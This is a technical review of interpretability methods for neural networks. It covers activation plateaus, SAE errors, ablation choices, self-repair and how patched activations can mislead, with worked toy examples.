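In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for the contrastive directions, 2.19 for the most active SAE features, and 2.02 for random directions. It was also 2.02 for averages of differences between unrelated natural activations, which have the same general statistics as the contrastive directions and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result held in five other models, with medians between 2.11 and 2.50 across all models and settings tested.

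The preference for pure directions is therefore consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be about 5% longer than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect p to be larger for a model's true features, which their candidates only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. At p = 3.4, an even mixture still needs to be only 15% longer than a pure direction.

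According to the paper, plateaus could also reflect general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved manifold without favoring any fixed direction. In preliminary work, a search for directions with high p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A value of p above 2 is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a feature.

### Regions with sharp boundaries

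Moving from one natural activation to another shows what lies beyond the edge of a plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at the last position after the first layer, and measured

d(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖

where F runs the rest of the model on the first prompt and t goes from 0 to 1. They used models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

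The curve for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very" was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between them. The curve for "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes barely alter the output. On this interpretation, the two "house" activations lie in different regions and the two "cloud" activations lie in the same one.

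Janiak and colleagues measured how a model's output changed as an activation moved in a straight line between two unrelated ten-token book excerpts, using 1,000 such pairs. The output typically jumped more sharply in larger models and later in training. In randomly initialised models it changed at a nearly constant rate, so the architecture alone does not produce the regions. In two-dimensional slices through activation space, blurred gradients became solid patches as training progressed, and some patches seemed to split. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations instead of moving them in straight lines.

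Stable regions are much larger than polytopes, the regions in which a ReLU network keeps the same units on and the same units off. Between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of comparable units in the last layer changed sign, while the output usually jumped only once. That count is a lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the other layers and any unit that switched twice. Many neighbouring polytopes must therefore compute nearly the same output, so the number of polytopes is a poor guide to how many distinct responses a model has.

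Many of these regions may correspond to tokens and not, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, to the meaning of the text. In their larger sample, when they scaled each curve to end at 1, pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently had the same last token, even when the excerpts had nothing else in common, while pairs whose slope exceeded 10 had different last tokens. This could be because, after a single layer, an activation still mostly represents the token at its own position.

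### Where the plateaus come from

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. The experimenters interpolated between two prompts while fixing either every attention block's output or every MLP block's output at its average over the interpolation. The plateaus disappeared when the MLP outputs were fixed but hardly changed when the attention outputs were fixed.

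Layer normalisation was another possible cause. The midpoint of a straight line between two activations is shorter than either end, and normalisation magnifies differences between short vectors. But the effect is modest for typical activations. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues report that natural activations have a typical length of about 56 and an average distance of about 40 between them. Between two such activations, the direction changes only about 15% faster at the midpoint than at the ends.

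The 2025 experiments used a curved path that avoids the shortening, and also tested a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation. The plateaus were almost identical. However, that version was fine-tuned from a model that had layer normalisation, and its MLP blocks may have retained behaviour learned before the removal. A working model can therefore have plateaus without layer normalisation, but a model trained without it from the start might not develop them.

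The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer after the perturbation. The MLP blocks were more sensitive to their inputs at the boundary than on the plateau, and this difference compounds across layers. If each of 30 layers stretched distances by 10% more at the boundary, the total stretch there would be about 17 times greater (1.1³⁰). The output can therefore jump sharply even if no single layer has a sharp threshold.

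In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues examined this stretching in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle through two activations, centred on the origin, and passed points along it through several middle layers. They measured how fast the output changed with the angle. Between two natural activations they found a peak in this speed, which they call a barrier. The two activations lay on opposite sides of the barrier, each in a slower region, or basin.

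They repeated the test with synthetic activations. Some were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and others were made by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations. Two synthetic activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

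However, each synthetic activation lay in a slow region, and the speed at a single activation did not show whether it was natural. This conflicts with a simple reading of the GPT-2 results, that only natural activations have plateaus. The methods differ as well as the models, since Finlayson and colleagues measured the effect of a few middle layers and, in some experiments, removed the surrounding text. In these larger models, the layers push natural activations apart from one another, which distinguishes them more than lying in a slow region does.

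There is also some evidence that the layers pull unusual activations back towards normal. Natural activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, whereas synthetic ones shrank at many layers. As the synthetic activations passed through more of Llama, their growth rate approached the natural one. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, but two activations can grow at the same rate in quite different places. Measuring the distance to natural activations at each layer would be a more direct test. (Models also partly compensate when a researcher removes a whole component, which may involve other mechanisms.)

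### Synthetic sums of features

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether adding SAE features together produces a realistic activation in GPT-2 small, as it would if activations were simply sums of independent features. They replaced each active feature in a natural activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. In a more careful version, they also matched the cosine similarities between the strongest feature and the others.

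They then moved natural activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the L2 distance after the last layer rose most steeply. The second column of the table gives the average perturbation length at that point. The third gives the average position of that point in a separate run, which measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target.

| Target | Length at steepest rise | Share of the way to the target |
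|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Features matched for frequency and similarity | 21.7 | 56% |
| Features matched for frequency only | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random vector with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

The more careful sums look nearly natural when measured by length, but most of their advantage over the simpler sums disappears in the last column because the simpler sums were further from the starting point. All these moves subtract the original activation, as in the experiments that Lee and Heimersheim criticised, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the added features.

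The results were different when the synthetic activations were the starting points. The output changed least around natural activations. The more careful sums were about as sensitive as the random vectors, and the simpler sums were more sensitive than either. A synthetic activation can thus trigger a change in output almost as readily as a natural one without having a plateau of its own. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to this gap, which suggests that natural activations have structure that frequency and pairwise similarity don't capture.

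### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions differ from the original activations. Wes Gurnee reported in March 2024 that replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token prediction more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. He called the SAE errors pathological. Rescaling the original activations to the length of their reconstructions had almost no effect, so the direction of the error had to be responsible.

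The ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would correspond to logit changes only about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the finding but questioned the control. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If later layers responded to only 192 of the 768 dimensions, an error spread evenly over all of them would have about half its length in those 192. An error of the same length confined to the 192 would change the logits about twice as much and produce about four times the KL divergence. Gurnee had suggested this explanation himself.

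When Lee and Heimersheim used random errors with the same covariance as natural activations, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same. They could not explain why the match varied considerably between layers. They also compared averages, which can hide individual reconstructions that do unusual damage.

SAE errors are partly predictable, even when a better control is used. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. An SAE therefore tends to make similar errors on similar activations. The paper proposes that the unpredictable part may differ in kind and include error that the SAE itself introduces.

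Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as to reconstruct the activation. Their reconstructions generally lie far from the original activation but have a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the error at layer 6, the output changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, and then changed steeply. (The average distance between two natural activations there is about 82.) Errors from ordinary SAEs instead followed the curve for covariance-matched random errors. An error of length 40 can therefore be nearly harmless or clearly damaging, depending on its direction.

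## What happens when part of an input or a network is removed?

To find out what a network relies on, researchers often remove part of an input, or one of the network's components, and measure how much worse the network performs. But the network still needs a number in every position, so the removed values have to be replaced with others. A deleted pixel still has some colour, and an ablated component still has an output, even if that output is zero. If the replacement is unlike anything the network processed in training, it can lower performance by itself. The measured drop then reflects both the lost information and the replacement.

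### Deleted pixels

Replacing part of an input can reduce a network's accuracy much more than the loss of information alone would. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

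ROAR (remove and retrain) tests methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, it replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, retrains the network, and checks whether accuracy falls further than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced. Three widely used gradient-based methods appeared to work when the network was not retrained. After retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often reduced it less.

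ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 retrainings for a smaller comparison and leaves out ImageNet, the largest of the usual datasets, because of the computation required. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

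A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one under study. Suppose two pixels always match and the original network uses only the first. If we remove the first pixel and retrain, the new network can use the second, and accuracy stays the same. ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels add to the rest of the image, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

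### Deleted words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that retraining also changes the question. They think it is clear why a single trained network's confidence drops, since someone replaced the words and this network responds to the replacement in this way. But they worry about what determines that response.

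Suppose a developer trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special "mask" token. Every measurement depends on the network's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the labelled data. As with other inputs far from the training data, that output depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings. The measured importance therefore partly reflects these factors, rather than what the network learned from its data, which is what people expect an explanation to describe.

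They make missing words a normal part of training by adding to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Unlike with ROAR, the network being explained is the one in use, but the developer has to train it this way first.

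The extra training also changed how well explanations scored. Sufficiency, a common score, is the fall in a network's confidence when it sees only the words that an explanation selects, so lower is better. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the best-scoring selections on a dataset of sentence pairs. The average score was 15.4 points for networks trained with missing words and −1.5 points for ordinary networks, which were slightly more confident about the fragments than about the full text. Such fragments were unfamiliar to the ordinary networks, which made it easy to find ones that pushed confidence to an extreme.

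They also compared five ways to remove words from the input of ordinary networks, using accuracy as a measure of how unfamiliar the result was. The best two were the mask token and an edit that stops the network from attending to the removed words. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it should produce the most natural text. A natural replacement can lower accuracy by changing what the text means. If "wonderful" replaces "terrible" in a film review, the network will probably misjudge the review. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of unfamiliarity when the replacement has its own meaning.

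### Shapley values and the data manifold

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit for a prediction among the input's features. Let v(S) be the network's average output when we fix only the features in the set S. With n features, the credit for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude i. This is the average change in output when we add feature i, over every order in which we could add the features.

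The result of removing features from an input depends on how we fill them in. The usual method copies the missing values from a randomly chosen example without regard to the known features, so it could combine one person's age of six with another person's doctorate. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this method off-manifold. Their on-manifold version draws the missing features from p(x′ | x_S), the distribution of complete examples x′ that share the known values x_S.

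One experiment compared off-manifold and on-manifold values on artificial data with 20 features that normally agree. In outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation had to give those five the most credit. Off-manifold values failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for about two-thirds at the highest noise level, while the on-manifold error rate was far lower. The off-manifold method mixes feature values from different examples, which creates new disagreements that the outlier detector reacts to.

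Off-manifold values can also hide what a network depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further so that changing only a person's recorded sex had little effect on the output. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, presumably by inferring sex from other features. Its off-manifold value for sex was zero, while the on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

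Computing on-manifold values requires either a model of p(x′ | x_S) or a second network trained to predict the original network's average output from partial inputs. The second network was more accurate on all four datasets tested and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original network, but it has to be retrained for every network it explains.

On-manifold values can also give credit to features that the network never uses. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs the first. When both are 1, the off-manifold values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, while the on-manifold values are 0.25 for each, because the second feature reveals the first. Splitting the credit is reasonable in a discrimination audit, where a proxy for sex matters as much as sex itself, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which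 inputs a mechanism uses.

### What to put in place of a component

The same problem arises inside a network. Suppose a component outputs 5.1 on half of all inputs and 4.9 on the other half, and a later unit subtracts 5 and passes on the result. The table shows the average squared change in the later unit's output when we replace the component's output in different ways.

| Replacement | Value used | Average squared change |
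|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25.01 |
| Average | 5 | 0.01 |
| Resampled from another input | 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.02 |
| Original plus Gaussian noise | noise with standard deviation 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Best constant | 5 | 0.01 |

The effect measured by zero ablation is about 2,500 times as large as the effect measured by mean ablation. The network does depend on this component's output being close to 5, but a fixed 5 would work almost as well, because only the variation of 0.1 carries information about the input.

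Replacing a component's output with its average can be misleading. Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability and a later unit squares it. The result is always 1, whatever the input. Mean ablation changes it to 0, which makes the component look important, while resampling leaves it at 1 and correctly shows no effect. The average of seven weekdays arranged in a circle has the same problem, because it lies at the centre, where there is no weekday.

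Resampling replaces a component's value with one it produced on another input, so the replacement carries information about the wrong input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the current input, from spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one. It can also contradict information from other components, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

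To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The constant a*, found by gradient descent, minimizes the expected value of L. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Since a* gives the network no more information about the input than zero, mean or resample ablation does, any extra loss from those methods must come from the replacement value.

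Li and Janson tested this on a standard task for GPT-2 small, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appears only once. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods on this task therefore came from the replacement.

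The best constant, a*, can be far from the values that the component normally produces, because nothing in the formula keeps it near them. A search for a useful value could therefore exploit unusual behaviour in later layers. The constant can also carry information about the task. If every prompt calls for a name, a* could raise the probability of all names, which would hide part of the component's role. Optimal ablation measures how much the network relies on the component for information about the particular input, which can be less than the component's whole contribution.

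The same method name can refer to different replacements. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean ablation" for making an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, attend equally to the current position and every earlier one. The head's output is then an average over the current prompt, so it still contains information about the input, unlike an average over other prompts.

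### When the replacement changed the conclusion

To find where a model recalls facts, researchers have used activation patching. They corrupt the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original outputs of a few components to see how much of the answer returns. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, and concluded that early and middle MLP layers were especially important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. The clear peak around layer 16 seen with noise barely stood out with replacement subjects. Across settings, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

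Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise disrupts a model's normal computation in the task with two names, though they don't conclude that the peak is an illusion. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy the answer to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. When noise corrupted the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When the researchers swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the new answer. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers brought back the model's full performance after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

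Noise can also make an effect look less localised than it is. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiment, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant, and looked at attention layers at the end of the prompt. The best group of five layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Because noise can either understate or overstate a group's effect, the direction of the error isn't predictable enough to correct for.

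The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit looks. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a model's performance on a task, and researchers test one by ablating everything else. Li and Janson evaluated a circuit that other researchers had found by hand for the task with two names. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods they tried, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower, which makes the hand-built circuit look poor. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit came from a detailed study of the model. But that argument assumes the circuit is right, which is what ablation is supposed to test.

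### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. After researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes change their outputs in a way that makes up for part of the loss, which is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving out any influence through later components. If nothing later responds to the head, ablating it should change the logit by the change in its direct effect. They define

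self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

For example, if a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by one with no direct effect and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models resampled individual attention heads on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on a different input. For many heads in later layers, the components after the head compensated on average for the change, an effect called self-repair. This compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

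Some of this repair is only a result of layer normalisation. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. In one Pythia head, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tested tokens under resampling and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different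 quantity.

Another part of the measured self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this erasure from true repair in a simple model with output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. In erasure, f = −x, so the output is always zero. In true repair, f is zero while x is normal and becomes u when someone changes x. Real erasure is usually partial. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, that is 0.7 of self-repair, though no backup has taken over. The ablation correctly measures the component's overall effect as 0.3, while its direct effect of 1 overstates it.

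*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. After the three main name mover heads were ablated, two heads that normally lower the probability of the copied name accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, known as backup name movers, raised the name's probability directly.

These backup heads are the best evidence that some self-repair is natural. Rushing and Nanda report that the heads also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They suggest that many layers work by improving a shared running guess, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. Removing the first head would then trigger something the model already does on normal inputs. This can't explain everything, since the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token. Rushing and Nanda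 also warn that many cases may be side effects of putting the model in a state it was never trained on, as the effect of normalisation appears to be.

All of these measurements come from models released by 2023. In 2026, Finlayson and colleagues found possible error correction in response to whole synthetic activations, but this doesn't show whether a particular component has a backup.

Self-repair also affects what optimal ablation measures. The best constant is selected partly for how well later layers compensate for it, so a component with a good backup can have almost no measured importance even if the model uses it on every normal input.

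## When does an unnatural activation mislead about how a model works?

Researchers usually intervene on a network to support a claim about how it works without intervention, such as "later layers use this direction to determine which name came first". They change the activation along that direction, and if the output changes as predicted, they count that as evidence for the claim. This evidence is misleading if the edit creates an unnatural activation that changes the output through a mechanism the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Many unnatural activations are harmless in this respect, and Grant and colleagues try to distinguish them from the harmful ones.

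### How far interventions stray

They first prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one. In the earlier example of a disc with radius r, no patched point is further than r√2 from the centre, because neither coordinate can differ from the centre's by more than r. The patched point (r, r) reaches this limit.

The proof extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose that swapping coordinates between natural points never leaves the natural region. Let t₁, …, t_d be values such that each tᵢ is the i-th coordinate of some natural point. We can start from a natural point whose first coordinate is t₁, copy in t₂ from a natural point that has it as its second coordinate, then t₃, and so on. Every step stays in the region, so the region contains (t₁, …, t_d), and therefore every combination of its coordinate values. The only convex regions with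 this property are axis-aligned boxes, but some regions with gaps also have it, such as the four corners of an axis-aligned square.

This shows that some patches leave the region, but not how many or by how much. If we draw both points at random from a disc, the patched point lands outside about 9% of the time. In a ball with 4,096 dimensions, swapping half the coordinates puts the patched point outside almost half the time, but usually by less than 1% of the radius.

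Natural activations don't fill a ball evenly, so Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move language model activations from natural ones. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a task about which attribute belongs to which entity. The test covered 100 contexts at four token positions in every layer. They also replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with SAE reconstructions.

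The third method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be following, with named variables. Gradient descent then looks for a rotation R of the activation in which a few coordinates act like one of those variables. The patch is

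ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRh′]

where D selects the coordinates to copy from the other input's activation h′. Training adjusts R until the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The share of patches that succeed is the interchange accuracy. Grant and colleagues tested 1,000 patches from Boundless DAS, a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

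For all three methods, the Earth Mover's Distance between natural and edited activations exceeded the baseline, which was the distance from natural activations to the natural activations that the edits were supposed to imitate. This was true even of mean-difference patching, which changed the model's behaviour as intended. These results don't prove that the methods are invalid, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that they do, because the distance counts shifts that have no effect on the network as much as any others.

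### Differences that don't matter

If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, any vector v with Wv = 0 is in the null-space of W. Adding it changes nothing, since W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ and any set X of activations. The behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Despite its name, this set needn't be a linear space. Suppose ψ(x) = max(0, x − 1) and the natural values of x run from 0 to 0.4. Adding 0.5 to x leaves ψ(x) at 0, but adding 1 makes it positive for any x above 0.

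A divergence inside the behavioural null-space is harmless to claims about the output of ψ, but it may still matter to claims about the steps inside ψ. If one row of the weight matrix W is (1, −1), adding (5, 5) to the input leaves that row's output the same, but it raises one of the two products by 5 and lowers the other by 5. This edit would mislead anyone studying the individual weights. But a researcher can only show that a direction has no effect by moving activations along it, perhaps further than any natural input would.

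An unnatural combination of natural values can be harmless too. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate b, and natural activations have either (a, b) = (1, 1) or (a, b) = (2, 3). Copying b from the first pair into the second gives (2, 1), which no input produces, but the output stays the same. This patch doesn't undermine a claim about which coordinates affect the output, but it would be a poor way to study how the network keeps a and b consistent with each other. Grant and colleagues argue that no complete list of harmless divergences can exist, because which divergences matter depends on the claim.

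### A flip through a silent unit

A divergence is more worrying when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is silent on natural activations. Grant and colleagues build a small network to show how this can happen. It reads a four-dimensional activation h and computes three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

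The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. There are two natural activations per class, A1 and A2 in class A and B1 and B2 in class B. To turn a class-B activation into class A, we add the difference between the class averages:

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
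| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the class to A, so a researcher who looked only at the output would record a 100% success rate. But B1 flips entirely through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation, so its flip is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

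The paper concludes that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an off-manifold circuit. This is true of B1, but B2 flips through u₁, as A1 does. After the patch, B2 gives the same three unit values as A1, so every later layer receives exactly what a natural class-A input would supply. However, the patched B2 keeps h₄ = 0.5 from class B, and without that value u₁ would be zero. The divergence is therefore harmless to claims about later layers, but it would mislead someone studying how this layer detects class A.

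Grant and colleagues suggest projecting each patched activation onto the convex hull of class A to see whether the flip survives. It doesn't, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip. In this network, however, the test can't distinguish a hidden pathway from an ordinary one. The hull is the line segment from A1 to A2, and both patched activations project onto its midpoint, the class-A average. This average scores 0 (last row of the table), so the network assigns it to class B, although every other point on the segment has a positive score. The projection therefore removes both B1's flip through a silent unit and B2's flip through an ordinary one.

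The average of two class-A activations thus isn't a class-A activation, which is another reason not to treat the hull as the manifold. A mean-difference patch can therefore fail even when it works as designed. Adding the difference to the class-B average gives the class-A average, but the network still outputs B.

Even a small change to an activation can switch on a hidden pathway. A1 and A2 are exactly at the threshold of u₃, so lowering h₃ by 0.01 is enough to switch it on. The network was built by hand, so it shows only that the problem is possible, not how often trained language models contain such pathways.

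### Effects that appear only in some contexts

An intervention can also change the network in a way that has no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number v₄ that comes from the rest of the context. The outputs are

y_A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

y_B = 0.25

y_C = u₃ + v₄ − 1

The largest output wins, and A wins a tie with B.

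For B1 after the patch, y_A and y_B are both 0.25 and y_C is v₄ − 0.5. The network answers A, as the researcher intended, until v₄ passes 0.75, and then it answers C. For the natural activation A1, y_C is only v₄ − 1, so the answer doesn't change to C until v₄ passes 1.25. The threshold is also 1.25 for B1 and B2 without the patch, and 1.5 for A2.

Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network outputs class C, which no natural activation would produce in that range. The paper gives a range half as wide, 0.75 to 1, because it considers only v₄, which it correctly says can't naturally produce class C below 1. B2 has no such range after the patch, because its unit values are the same as A1's.

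A researcher who ran the experiment with v₄ only below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. Testing more contexts helps but can't rule out a rare effect. If 1% of contexts expose a dormant change, a test on 100 random contexts has a 37% chance of missing it. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test interventions in varied contexts and report any divergence outside the null-space.

### Directions that only look meaningful

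Another kind of false confirmation comes from parts of an activation that normally cancel out. Suppose a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying just h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is −1. The patch reproduces the other input's output perfectly by changing a coordinate that normally makes no difference. Grant and colleagues, who give this example, think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

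Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a closely related effect is common when researchers search for a direction to patch. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one copies only the component along v from the other activation:

ĥ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The output will change as intended only if the two activations differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. In a direction that the network really uses, both conditions hold for the same reason. But a search can also satisfy them by combining two unrelated directions. One, d, is causally disconnected: it differs between the inputs but has no effect on anything later. The other, m, is dormant: it could change the output, but it hardly varies between natural inputs. If v = (d + m)/√2, the patch adds

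½(d·h′ − d·h)(d + m)

The difference along the disconnected direction sets the size of a push along the dormant one.

For example, a network with one input x could have hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is also 5.

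Both patched activations are unnatural, because natural ones always have h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = 0. The misleading patch is closer to a natural activation in straight-line distance (2.45, compared with 2.83 for the patch of h₃), so a researcher who chose the closer patch would pick the misleading one.

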